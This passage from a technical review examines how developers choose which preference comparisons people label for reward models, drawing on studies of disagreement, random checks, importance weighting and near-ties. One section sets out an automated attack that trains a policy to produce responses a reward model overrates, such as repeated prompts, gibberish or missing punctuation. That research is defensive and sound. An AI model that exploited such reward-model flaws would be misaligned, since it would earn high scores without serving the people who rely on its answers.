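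The developer has given up catching 120 disputed errors to catch about three confident ones, which is a good trade only if a confident error does more than 36 times as much harm. By this count, mixing the two strategies is never better than using the better one alone, but it does provide an estimate of how common confident errors are. If 300 checks find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate among the undisputed comparisons is below 1%, or fewer than 90 errors in all. If they find three, the rate is probably between 0.2% and 2.9%, which is imprecise but enough to show that the problem exists.

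Finding one confident error is more useful if it reveals the cause of many others. If all 100 confident errors come from an undeserved bonus for length, finding one may be enough for the developer to notice the pattern. If they come from ten unrelated causes with ten errors each, 300 checks have only a 29% chance of finding an error from any particular cause.

Random checks take a lot of work when the errors that matter are rare. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost give the example of a classifier that screens web pages for hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. If the classifier is right about 95% of pages of each kind, people have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one that it missed, and they will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

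### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Attenberg and colleagues object that methods based on uncertainty "look exactly where we don't want to look", because a developer already knows that the model is unreliable there. They instead paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to submit web pages they expected a classifier to get wrong. The more confident the classifier was in its mistake, the more the worker earned, up to 50 cents. Trusted reviewers decided whether the classifier had been wrong.

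The team needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the team added instant feedback from the classifier, workers turned to harmless pages it had flagged, which were easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about them. The team then created separate tasks for missed pages and wrongly flagged pages, which also made irrelevant submissions easier to reject.

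Reviewers also checked pages sampled evenly across the range of the classifier's confidence scores, a method that finds more errors than drawing pages uniformly at random. They found errors in 9% of the pages checked for hate speech and 16% of those checked for adult content, compared with 27% and 25% of the pages the workers submitted. In a quarter of the errors that the workers found, the classifier had rated an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence.

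Those percentages are shares of the pages workers submitted, not of the pages they looked at. Workers saw the classifier's verdict before submitting and could drop their failed attempts, so the results don't show how many errors an hour of human effort finds. The comparison also doesn't include targeted review. As Attenberg and colleagues point out, reviewers could have found more errors by checking only low-confidence pages, but they would have missed every error the classifier made with high confidence.

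A model trained on some of the workers' finds classified others quite accurately, so the finds had patterns in common and were not just oddities. It did poorly on the errors from the random checks, which lay in different areas. Attenberg and colleagues warn that training on such finds is risky, because oversampling a model's biggest mistakes can ruin it, much as a few outliers can distort a line fitted to data. Still, some established methods do well by giving extra weight to cases the current model gets wrong.

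The same game could work for reward models, with people writing pairs of answers in which the model confidently prefers the worse one. A person can think of the 100-sentence answer that all five reward models overrate. To guide workers, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes learning readable rules that approximate a model's confident predictions, then challenging workers to find exceptions to one rule at a time. For a reward model, one rule might be that the longer answer wins, and most people could quickly think of an exception.

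### Automated search for responses that fool the reward model

Bukharin and colleagues use reinforcement learning to do the searching. They train an attacking policy to write responses that one reward model, the target, scores highly and another scores poorly. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the other model's, the attacker's reward for a response is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above the starting policy's average score on that prompt, and R₁ − C otherwise

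The constant C is large enough that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. The team tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so the attacker gains most by finding responses that the second model scores very low.

The attacks worked on three leading reward models. One, with 27 billion parameters, gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human annotators judged about 50 examples from each method and agreed that the reward model had scored the worse response higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. Automated judges were not always as reliable. On attacks against the Llama-based reward model, where people confirmed 83%, a 405-billion-parameter Llama model confirmed only 24%. The two Llama models may share some errors, which would be a reason to keep people involved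 in checking.

The team repairs a reward model by adding about 1,000 training pairs that need no human labels. Each pair has an ordinary response as the preferred answer and an attack as the rejected one. The attacker then searches the retrained model for new weaknesses, and after two rounds it no longer succeeds. In tests with real preference data, policies trained on the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. Another method, which adds random responses from other prompts, also helped but gave less stable training. The repaired model scored 84.0% on RewardBench and the ordinary one 83.3%, so most of the benefit would not show up in a standard accuracy test.

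This search also relies on disagreement, because it looks for responses that the target reward model scores high and the second scores low. As Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge, it can miss a bad response that all the reward models rate highly. Their results therefore support a version of targeting in which the system creates disputed cases instead of waiting for them to appear in the pool. In a test with two reward models, the attacker's measure of disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among the attacks (−0.70).

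Adversarial search takes about three times as much computing time as ordinary RLHF, but it uses few of the human labels that targeting needs, so a developer could use both.

### Selection by known errors

Human labels can also direct later labelling by showing where the reward model has already failed. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used this approach to build a dataset of 26 million preference pairs. They kept a set of comparisons that people had checked carefully and tested each new version of the reward model on it. For every checked comparison, the system retrieved k similar ones from a large unlabelled pool, where

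k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

and p is the probability that the reward model gives to the correct answer. A comparison that the model gets wrong leads to eight more, whether it was wrong narrowly or with full confidence. One that it gets right with a probability of 0.6 leads to four, and one at 0.9 leads to one. The rule therefore combines known errors with uncertainty. Language models labelled most of the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts.

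Labelling comparisons similar to known errors can reveal a confident error that every ensemble member shares, as long as the checked set contains a similar error. It works especially well with random checks if errors cluster, as they did in Attenberg and colleagues' experiments. In the invented example, 300 random checks find about three confident errors. If the developer then labels eight comparisons similar to each, and half of those are also confident errors, about 27 extra labels reveal another 13. The share of labels that reveal a confident error rises from 1.1% for the random checks alone to about 5% for the random and extra labels combined, and the break-even cost falls from 36 to about 8.

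*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* traces classifiers' confident errors to systematic biases in the training data. It uses answers from an oracle, a source of correct labels such as a person, to guide the search for these errors.

The final Skywork reward models outperformed earlier open models on seven benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that error-driven selection helped, because the data also differed in size and quality. In smaller tests of individual components, Liu and colleagues found that labels from language models alone improved the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation improved it by 2.3. These tests did not compare error-driven selection with random or uncertainty-based selection.

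They did find that careful labelling matters. Starting from a reward model that scored 71.0, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. Notes on the type of task and what to look for increased the gain to 1.1 points, and a full protocol that also let annotators use search engines and other tools increased it to 3.2. Careful labelling is therefore another alternative to labelling as many disputed comparisons as possible, and a developer with a fixed number of human hours may gain more from it than from choosing comparisons better.

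### What "best available" would require

If each label corrects at most one error, targeting disputed comparisons beats random choice only when errors are common enough among them to outweigh any extra harm done by confident errors. For example, if a confident error does three times as much harm as a disputed one, errors must be more than three times as common among disputed comparisons as among confident ones. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that errors were roughly 2 to 8 times as common among disputed comparisons for their reward model, but they did not measure the relative harm. A developer could estimate it by correcting 100 disputed errors in one copy of a reward model and 100 confident errors in another, training a policy on each, and asking people how much each policy had improved.

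Researchers would need a wider comparison to show that targeting is the best available use of human judgement. Each method would need the same number of human hours, including time spent on failed searches and difficult cases. Developers would also have to retrain the reward model on the resulting labels, since a method that finds many errors may still improve the model little. The methods should include mixtures, such as disputed comparisons plus a few hundred random checks and the neighbours of any errors those checks reveal. None of these studies included such a comparison. Xu and colleagues tested only random referral as an alternative, and Attenberg and colleagues compared their workers only with spot checks.

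## Whether disagreement predicts reward errors

The arguments for and against targeting all depend on how often a reward model is wrong when its ensemble disagrees, compared with when it agrees. The worked examples so far assumed these error rates, but researchers can measure them. An early test on language models gave poor results for targeting.

### A negative result on summaries

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used a pool of about 93,000 human comparisons between machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. Their program selected 4,096 labeled comparisons, each time drawing 16 at random and picking one. Each reward model in the ensemble began as a copy of the same 417-million-parameter language model, small by today's standards, with a new random output layer. They then trained all layers of each reward model on its own random half of the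 labels.

They tried four rules for picking one comparison out of the 16:

- choose at random
- choose the comparison on which the model's prediction is closest to 50–50
- pick an ensemble member at random and choose the comparison to which it gives the highest reward (Thompson sampling)
- choose the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities vary most

Over five training runs, none of the other rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice did. The result was the same with 1,024 labels, and when the models were tested on summaries of news articles, which served as out-of-distribution data.

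The news articles were a weak test of generalization, though. A reward model of this size trained on all the Reddit labels matched people's preferences on 61.8% of Reddit comparisons and 61.4% of news comparisons, so there was little misgeneralization for targeting to reduce.

A selection rule can also fail when its uncertainty estimates are good, such as when all the comparisons in the pool are about equally informative. To test the estimates themselves, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew artificial labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on some of them, and checked whether each ensemble's members disagreed more where its predictions were further from the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error (1 if the two orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated) rose from 0.25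 with three members to 0.36 with 42. At best, disagreement explained about 13% of the variance in error.

A correlation of 0.36 is weak but not useless. If disagreement and error are related like two correlated normal variables, the more disputed of two random comparisons has the larger error 62% of the time. The most disputed tenth of the comparisons then contains about a quarter of the worst tenth of the errors, two and a half times as many as a random tenth would. The true correlation may be lower, because errors were measured against another reward model, and any mistake it shared with the ensemble did not count as an error.

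### What went wrong

Gleave and Irving suspect that the reward models in their ensemble were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Staying close to that model lets a reward model learn from few labels but limits how far the ensemble's members can diverge. They suggested training several smaller language models from scratch instead, or finding a way to imitate an ensemble of thousands with little compute. Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed that reward models from separate pretraining runs share fewer errors.

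Irving was more cautious about the cause in a podcast interview later that year, Filan's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. He agreed that starting from the same model confounded the result, but he was not confident that it was the only cause. He also said that developers rarely build more varied ensembles because of the memory required. Fine-tuning even a fifth of the weights of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, takes 28 gigabytes per member, or 280 gigabytes for ten members.

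Later work suggests that a common starting point can't be the whole explanation. In Asghari and colleagues' study, the output heads also shared one model, yet choosing pairs by the heads' disagreement brought a large gain. The candidates came from the current policy, and a simulated rater labeled them. Gleave and Irving used labels from people, who often disagree. They also used a fixed pool, which they warned might understate the benefit of active learning.

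In the interview, Irving said the reward models were calibrated overall but had "failed to do the separation" between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. A reward model is calibrated if people choose a response 70% of the time when the model gives it a 70% chance, and likewise for other probabilities. Suppose it gives one response a 70% chance in each of 100 comparisons. People are split 50–50 on half of the comparisons and 90–10 in favour of that response on the other half. They choose it 70% of the time overall, so the model is calibrated, but every prediction is off by 20 points. Good calibration therefore doesn't help a developer find the errors.

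### How noisy answers draw labels

Noise most directly affects the rule that picks the comparison closest to 50–50, because it tends to pick toss-ups, such as Irving's example of a question whose answer depends on the person's mood. Suppose a tenth of the pool are toss-ups and the model has learned to recognize them. If the rule chooses from 16 comparisons drawn at random, at least one will be a toss-up 81% of the time, so about four-fifths of the labels would go to toss-ups, compared with a tenth under random choice. Gleave and Irving think something like this happened with the summaries, where the noise varied greatly between comparisons and was often large enough to "drown out" the epistemic uncertainty.

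Disagreement is supposed to avoid the problem, but noise can affect it too. Each member learns from a finite sample of people's answers, and where those answers are close to coin tosses, the samples differ more. Suppose that each member has in effect seen its own n labels on comparisons like the one in question, and that people choose A with probability p. The members' estimates of p then have a variance of about

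p(1−p) / n

which is largest when p is 0.5. Information gain is approximately that variance divided by 2p(1−p) ln 2, so the noise cancels and leaves 1/(2n ln 2) whatever the split. If the developer instead measures the variance of the difference between the two scores, it comes to about 1/(n p(1−p)), which is smallest when p is 0.5. The table gives the three measures for n = 100.

| How people split | Variance of predicted probability | Information gain (bits) | Variance of score difference |
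|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.0025 | 0.007 | 0.04 |
| 95–5 | 0.0005 | 0.007 | 0.21 |

Although the members have seen equally many labels on both comparisons, a rule based on the variance of predicted probabilities, like the fourth one Gleave and Irving tried, rates the toss-up five times as high. This uncertainty is epistemic by definition, since more labels would reduce it, but there is little value in learning that a split is 50–50 rather than 53–47. A rule based on raw scores has the opposite problem, because it favours comparisons with a clear winner. Real ensemble members learn from overlapping labels, so the actual variances would be smaller, but the calculation shows that the choice of formula can determine which comparisons get labelled.

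Separating the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on an assumption about where the noise comes from. In *RewardUQ*, Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026) make the usual assumption that each response has one fixed true reward and all the randomness lies in people's choices between two responses, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) let the reward vary as well, and their model predicts both its average and its spread. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time. If rewards are fixed, A's reward must be 1 point higher than B's. If each reward instead varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, A's average reward must be about 2 points higher to produce the same 73%. Because both descriptions predict the same choices, collecting more labels on that comparison cannot show which is right.

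Noise can also make an uncertainty score look better at finding errors than it is. Lou and colleagues measured the accuracy of a single reward model and of an ensemble on comparisons whose uncertainty fell within a threshold, and also examined uncertainty on familiar and unfamiliar samples. They conclude that uncertainty indicates how reliable the rewards are, which favours targeting. But even a perfect reward model, one that predicts exactly how people split on every comparison, would be marked wrong on 40% of the comparisons where people split 60–40 and on 5% of those where they split 95–5, if it were tested against one person's answer each time. Its uncertainty would predict these apparent errors very well, although a label could not correct any of them. Some of the relation that Lou and colleagues found between uncertainty and accuracy may come from this noise.

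The training method that gave the tested models their highest accuracy on RewardBench did not give them the best uncertainty estimates. Developers who choose a reward model by its benchmark accuracy may therefore get one that is worse at identifying which uncertain cases to label.

### Confident and unconfident errors

Yang and colleagues compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty:

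- 20 small output heads on a frozen language model, the design that *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses
- eight sets of adapters, which are small trainable additions to the layers of the language model
- dropout, which switches off random parts of one model's output features 20 times and measures how much the reward changes
- a single linear output layer, whose uncertainty depends on how well the training data cover the features of a response

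Each method produces a score and an uncertainty for every response. The interval for a response runs from

score − β × uncertainty to score + β × uncertainty

where β sets the width. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. Suppose β is 2 and the responses score 3 and 1. If the uncertainty of each is 0.4, the intervals run from 2.2 to 3.8 and from 0.2 to 1.8, so the prediction is confident. If it is 0.6, the lower interval reaches up to 2.2 and the higher one down to 1.8, so the prediction is unconfident.

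The prediction is true if people preferred the higher-scoring response and false if they did not. Since the model can be confident or uncertain in either case, there are four possible outcomes. The confident-false rate is the share of all comparisons on which the model is confident and wrong, and targeting is likely to skip these errors. Two invented reward models tested on 1,000 comparisons show why this rate has to be read alongside the other three.

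| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and true | 640 | 540 |
| Unconfident and true | 160 | 360 |
| Confident and false | 60 | 60 |
| Unconfident and false | 140 | 40 |
| Error rate when unconfident | 47% | 10% |
| Error rate when confident | 9% | 10% |

Both models have a confident-false rate of 6%, but only model A's uncertainty predicts its errors, and it does so very well. Model B has the same rate only because it makes half as many mistakes as model A.

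Yang and colleagues rank methods by a score that combines the outcomes. Writing CT and CF for the confident-true and confident-false rates and w for overall accuracy, the score is

CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w)

Model A scores 0.60 and model B scores 0.37. If model B were confident about everything, its score would rise to 0.62, above model A's, even though a developer could not use it to target labels. The ranking therefore mixes accuracy with useful uncertainty. Replacing 0.2 with 0 would isolate useful uncertainty, giving model A 0.5 and both versions of model B 0. Yang and colleagues chose 0.2 because with 0 the score can't distinguish an accurate model from an inaccurate one, and they acknowledge that the score may not capture everything that matters in use.

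They trained the methods on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each and tested them on RewardBench. The language models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but the team ran adapters and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion. The linear layer scored highest in most settings but scored below the 20 heads on one of the datasets.

The *RewardUQ* project page lists the starting model as the most important factor. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better with one of Liu and colleagues' Skywork reward models than with a general-purpose model, where they did worse than adapters and dropout, which adjust the language model itself. Yang and colleagues report that the Skywork models had higher accuracy and a better balance of confident-true and confident-false predictions. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so some of their disappointing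 results with targeting may reflect poor features more than a flaw in targeting itself.

Larger models gained less on the ranking than their accuracy would suggest, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. As the models grew, the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. If confident errors decline more slowly than errors in general, they will make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes, and labels targeted at uncertain cases will miss them. The calibration results showed little sign of this problem, with the average gap between predicted and observed preference rates below 10 percentage points for most methods.

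*RewardUQ* did not use any of these estimates to choose which comparisons to label, and it did not train policies. Its final tests don't separate familiar comparisons from unfamiliar ones, so they can't show whether uncertainty predicts errors less well on data further from the training set. Xu and colleagues' referral results are more encouraging, but their uncertainty estimates were based on a pair's distance to the training data, so the results don't show that ensemble disagreement would work as well.

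### Ten reward models that differ

When identically trained reward models give very different scores to the same response, their disagreement might indicate that the scores are unreliable. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same dataset of about 50,000 comparisons. To save computing time, they partly trained one two-billion-parameter model, froze it, and trained ten output heads on top of it.

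The ten heads then scored the preferred responses in RewardBench's four categories, and the variance across heads averaged more than 4 in every category. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, and a 2-point lead between two responses corresponds to an 88% preference. The heads also differed in the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so constant offsets between heads do not explain all of the variation.

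The study shows that the heads disagree, but not that they disagree more on the pairs they get wrong. If the variance were 2 on half of the pairs and 10 on the other half, the average would be 6 wherever the errors fell. Targeting high-variance pairs would find nearly all of the errors if they were in the high-variance half, and almost none if they were in the low-variance half. The paper's mathematical model does not help decide between these cases, because it assumes that every reward estimate equals the true reward plus random noise that averages zero, which leaves out any error that the heads share.

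Banerjee and colleagues also used the variance in training, which provides an indirect test. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with an ordinary penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and 80 with a penalty that grew with the variance of the reward. They scored the results with a larger reward model. With the ordinary penalty, 29% of the policies ended up worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% with the variance-based penalty. Average quality did not differ significantly, so the main effect was more consistent outcomes. This could be because the variance identifies responses with unreliable rewards, or because the altered penalty restrains training more generally. Shuffling the variances among the responses and repeating the training would help distinguish these explanations.

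### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures how the rate of real errors changes with disagreement, separately for familiar and unfamiliar comparisons. Gleave and Irving came closest, but their unfamiliar data were hardly more difficult than the familiar data, and they used another reward model as the ground truth.

A better test would use an ensemble like those developers use for targeting and two sets of comparisons, one similar to its training data and one on which its accuracy is known to drop. Researchers would sample comparisons from each set at every level of disagreement, including many on which the members agree, and plot how often the ensemble's choice contradicts what most people prefer. If that error rate rises steeply with disagreement on the familiar comparisons but stays flat on the unfamiliar ones, targeting would help find errors in the first set but do no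 better than random sampling in the second, where the ensemble makes more errors.

The test needs several people's answers to each comparison, because a single answer that contradicts the reward model could mean either that the model is wrong or that the annotator is unusual. If 70% of people prefer one response, the majority of nine people will pick it 90% of the time, compared with 70% for a single person. Nine answers to each of 1,000 comparisons would take 9,000 labels, about a tenth of the number in the Reddit pool. Comparisons that split the nine people 5–4 would need a separate group, because a vote that close doesn't reliably show which response most people prefer.

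## Whether actively collected labels give a distorted picture

Targeting makes the labelled comparisons unrepresentative of the pool they came from, which statisticians call sampling bias. The first labels are usually a random sample, but each later choice depends on what the model has learned so far, so unusual cases make up a growing share of the training data. In the efficiency argument, this bias is harmless only because of two assumptions, that the network can represent a reward that is right about every comparison and that the labels cover enough of the pool to rule out rewards that are not.

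### A mistake that more labels never correct

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example in which neither assumption holds. The data are points on a line, each with a true answer of yes or no, and they fall into four groups. The learner picks a threshold and answers no for points to its left and yes for points to its right. No threshold gives the right answer for every point.

| Group, from left to right | Share of the data | True answers | Errors if the threshold is in the middle of C | Errors if the threshold is between A and B |
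|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | No | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5% | Yes | 5% | 0 |
| C | 5% | No in the left half, yes in the right half | 0 | 2.5% |
| D | 45% | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The learner starts with a few random labels. Groups A and D hold 90% of the data, so these labels may well all come from there. The learner puts its first threshold about halfway between those two groups, inside group C, and queries the unlabelled point closest to it. That point and all later queries are in group C. The labels move the threshold to the middle of the group, where "no" changes to "yes". The learner never queries group B, because its points lie well to the left of the threshold and seem to be clear cases of "no". Even with infinitely many labels, the learner's error rate settles at 5%, although the best threshold has a rate of 2.5%.

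Random labels lead to the better threshold. Out of 10,000 random labels, about 500 come from group B and 250 from the left half of group C, so a threshold between A and B makes about 250 fewer mistakes on the training data. This example contradicts the claim that targeting affects only the speed of learning, because targeting also changes the final threshold.

The error comes partly from the rule's rigid form. If every point in group C were a yes, the first few answers would move the threshold left until the learner reached group B, and it would end with a perfect rule. A neural network could fit all four groups, but only with labels from group B, and selecting uncertain cases would not collect any if the network were confidently wrong about B. A larger random sample at the start reduces this risk. Twenty random labels miss group B 36% of the time and 100 miss it 0.6% of the time, though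 rarer groups need a much larger sample.

Dasgupta also describes a learner that avoids the problem. It keeps every threshold that still does nearly as well as the best one, requests labels for points where those thresholds disagree, and infers the label where they all agree. At the start, any threshold between A and D fits, so the thresholds disagree about group B and the learner requests labels there. An ensemble of reward models offers the same protection only if its members disagree about B.

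This caution limits the saving. Suppose the best available rule has error rate ν and the learner must get within a small margin ε of it. Ignoring constants, the cautious learner needs ν²/ε² labels and random labelling needs ν/ε², so the saving is a factor of roughly 1/ν, or 40 if ν is 2.5%. The largest reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained on summaries disagreed with about 29% of individual preference labels. If no model could do much better, the factor would be about 3.5.

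### Weighting the labels

Importance weighting corrects sampling bias by making over-represented cases count for less in training. Each label's weight is its group's share of the pool divided by that group's share of the labels. If hard cases are 10% of the pool and 50% of the labels, each hard label gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each ordinary label gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Out of 1,000 labels, the 500 hard ones then count as 100 and the 500 ordinary ones as 900, which matches the pool's split of 10% hard and 90% ordinary cases.

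Weights also correct estimates of accuracy. Suppose a reward model is wrong on 40% of hard comparisons and 5% of ordinary ones, and hard comparisons make up half of the labelled set but only a tenth of the pool. Its error rate is then 22.5% on the labelled set and 8.5% on the pool. Weighting the labelled comparisons to match the pool gives the 8.5% figure. A developer who tests the model only on targeted comparisons, without weights, would greatly overestimate its error rate on the pool.

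Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, use such weights to build a learner that reliably approaches the best available rule. Their method decides whether to label each example as it arrives. Most targeting instead picks from a fixed pool and never picks the same comparison twice, which complicates the weights. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights for that case:

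v = 1 + [(N − M) / (N − m)] × [1 / ((N − m + 1) q) − 1]

Here N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels, m is the comparison's position in the selection order, and q is the probability that the system would choose it at that step. If the system chooses at random, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. Every weight is also 1 if people label the whole pool. With 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000, a hard comparison that was five times as likely to be chosen as it would be at random gets a weight of 0.28 if it was chosen first and 0.2 if it was chosen last.

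Weighting cannot correct for comparisons that had no chance of being selected. A system that always takes the highest-scoring comparison gives the others no chance, so weighting would not help with group B. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time, or drawing comparisons with higher probabilities for higher scores.

In Dasgupta's example, the learner needs both random choice and weighting to find the better threshold. Suppose it picks 100 of its 1,000 labels at random from a very large pool, and about five of them come from group B. Without weights, about 450 labels from the left half of group C outnumber those five, and the threshold stays in the wrong place. With weights, each random label counts about ten times, so group B counts as 50 labels and the left half of C as about 25, and the learner moves the threshold to the better position. But the other 900 labels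 get weights close to zero, because the learner was almost certain to choose them, so it has in effect trained on 100 random labels. The learner wastes fewer labels if its probability of choosing a case rises gradually with uncertainty.

### Why the correction can hurt a neural network

Farquhar and colleagues tested their weights on linear regression and on a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified small images of handwritten digits. In both cases, the weights removed the sampling bias from estimates of a fixed model's error. Training with the weights improved the regression, but the network did slightly worse on new images than it did without them. Weighted training also gave results similar to or slightly worse than unweighted training when the team used images of clothing, estimated uncertainty differently, or balanced the classes.

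They attribute this result to two biases that had cancelled each other out before weighting. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error is too low. Targeting adds unusually hard examples, which raises the training error. In an invented example, the true average error is 0.50 and overfitting lowers the training error to 0.40. The hard examples raise it to 0.48, so training minimizes something close to the true error. Weighting removes the hard examples' influence and returns the training error to 0.40. Linear regression hardly overfitted, so it had little bias for the hard examples to offset.

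Reward models are also large networks trained on relatively few labels, so leaving the labels unweighted may suit them too. But these experiments tested the networks on ordinary images from the same source as the training data, so they don't show how weighting affects misgeneralization. Farquhar and colleagues expect weighting to matter less when the training data don't represent the test data, because that mismatch has a larger effect than the sampling bias. They still recommend weights for measuring a finished model's accuracy, where they have little downside and usually help.

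### When the pool has the wrong proportions

Supporters of the identification argument can reply that targeting is meant to distort the sample. In the CoinRun example, distinguishing cases made up 1 in 1,000 comparisons in the pool, and targeting raised them to 1 in 100 labels. Importance weighting would give each of them a weight of about 0.1, so the 50 distinguishing cases in 5,000 labels would count as only five, the same as under random choice. This would remove the extra emphasis on rare cases, which is needed to remedy misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues and Tamkin and colleagues both improved results with training data that was unrepresentative in the same way.

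The pool's proportions are the right target only if the reward model will face the same mix in use. If distinguishing cases are 1% of the labels but will be 30% of comparisons in deployment, the same formula gives them a weight of 30 instead of 0.1. Developers rarely know the deployment share, so they have reason not to correct very precisely towards either mix. They can still tell whether some cases are over-represented or missing entirely. Extra labels on rare cases can help a reward model in new situations, while its errors on a group with no labels, like group B, go uncorrected.

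### Cases the model cannot learn

The reply depends on the model learning something from the over-represented cases. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) found that models answering questions about pictures did not learn from many of these cases. The team tried eight selection methods, including several based on uncertainty and one on disagreement, with five models and four datasets. None reliably did better than random choice, and some did worse.

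To find out why, they trained a model on the whole pool and recorded its confidence in each correct answer throughout training. Confidence stayed low for 25 to 30% of the examples in one large dataset. Some of these questions required reading text in the picture (a word on a car, for example), and others required outside knowledge (the meaning of a symbol on a car's hood). In a second dataset, many such questions were too vague to have one answer or needed several steps of reasoning. The selection methods picked these hard examples first and moved to easier ones only when the hard ones ran low.

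A person could answer many of these questions without hesitation, so the uncertainty is not all aleatoric. But labelling more of them did not remove it, because the models could not use the answers. Disagreement can't distinguish this kind of uncertainty from the kind that labels remove. When Karamcheti and colleagues deleted half of the pool, mostly unlearnable examples, the selection methods became two to three times as label-efficient as random choice. Deleting a quarter or a tenth helped less. A developer can't copy this procedure directly, because it used labels for the entire pool to decide what to delete.

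*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that difficult preference pairs can also make a policy worse under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. The researchers trained models on half of the data, measured how badly these models predicted the labels in the other half, and called the worst-predicted pairs difficult. Across four language models of seven to nine billion parameters, including the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%. Training on the easiest half in random order did about as well as training on it from easy to hard, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs.

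Wrong labels did not seem to be the main cause, because performance still dropped when Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with three billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion, which suggests that many difficult pairs were too hard for the smaller model.

Leaving out difficult pairs could also remove the cases that targeting is meant to find. The models were confidently wrong on pairs with a large penalty, and the labels for those pairs might correct an error the models share. Gao and colleagues used a reward model to judge responses to 805 general prompts, so a policy could score better on that test while still making mistakes on rare cases. Their result is a reason not to fill a training set with difficult pairs, but it doesn't show that all of them are worthless.

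### Near-ties and wrong answers

People also make more mistakes when two options are nearly equal. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast its owner wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. With a popular method called volume removal, the robot picks each question to rule out as many possible rewards as it can, so it asks the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. A reliable answer would eliminate half of the possible speeds, but nobody can tell the two options apart.

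With two options, volume removal scores a question by

2p̄(1 − p̄)

where p̄ is the probability, averaged over all the rewards still possible, that the person picks the first option. The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p̄ is one half. This happens when half of the possible rewards strongly favour each option, but also when the two options are identical and the answer says nothing.

Information gain distinguishes these cases. Suppose the owner's satisfaction falls by 1 point for each metre per second away from the ideal speed, and choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. An owner whose ideal is 3 metres per second picks 4.9 over 5.1 only 55% of the time, but picks 2 over 8 about 98% of the time. If all ideal speeds are equally likely, volume removal scores both questions 0.5, while the expected information gain is 0.007 bits for the first and 0.76 bits for the second.

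In simulations of four robot tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers than choosing them by volume removal. They also tested both methods with 15 people on simulated robots and 12 on a real one. Participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier. They also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions in the two simulated tasks where they compared the final behaviour.

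Vote variance has a similar weakness and can select many near-ties. If near-ties make up 10% of the pool, and people label them correctly 55% of the time and other comparisons 90% of the time, random selection produces 13.5% wrong labels. If near-ties make up half of the selected comparisons, 27.5% of the labels are wrong.

Information gain can account for a near-tie only if the ensemble's members score the two options about equally. Suppose one member scores A 3 points above B, another scores B 3 points above A, and people actually consider them equal. Each member predicts a clear preference, so the question looks easy to answer and informative, but the person's answer is effectively a coin toss. Training on that one answer then favours one of two wrong rewards. Collecting answers from several people would reveal the tie, and letting people answer "about equal" might too. Bıyık and colleagues'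 model of that answer includes a parameter for the smallest difference people notice. At the value they used, the model gives people a 46% chance of calling two identical options equal. In their simulations, allowing "about equal" reduced wrong answers with either method.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of language-model responses that other language models had rated almost equally. In two widely used datasets, about half of the pairs had ratings less than 1 point apart. The researchers trained separate policies with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels, and performance fell as the rating gaps shrank. They then used DPO only on the clearer pairs and trained the policy to imitate the preferred response in the closest ones. This worked better than DPO alone on three benchmarks judged by language models.

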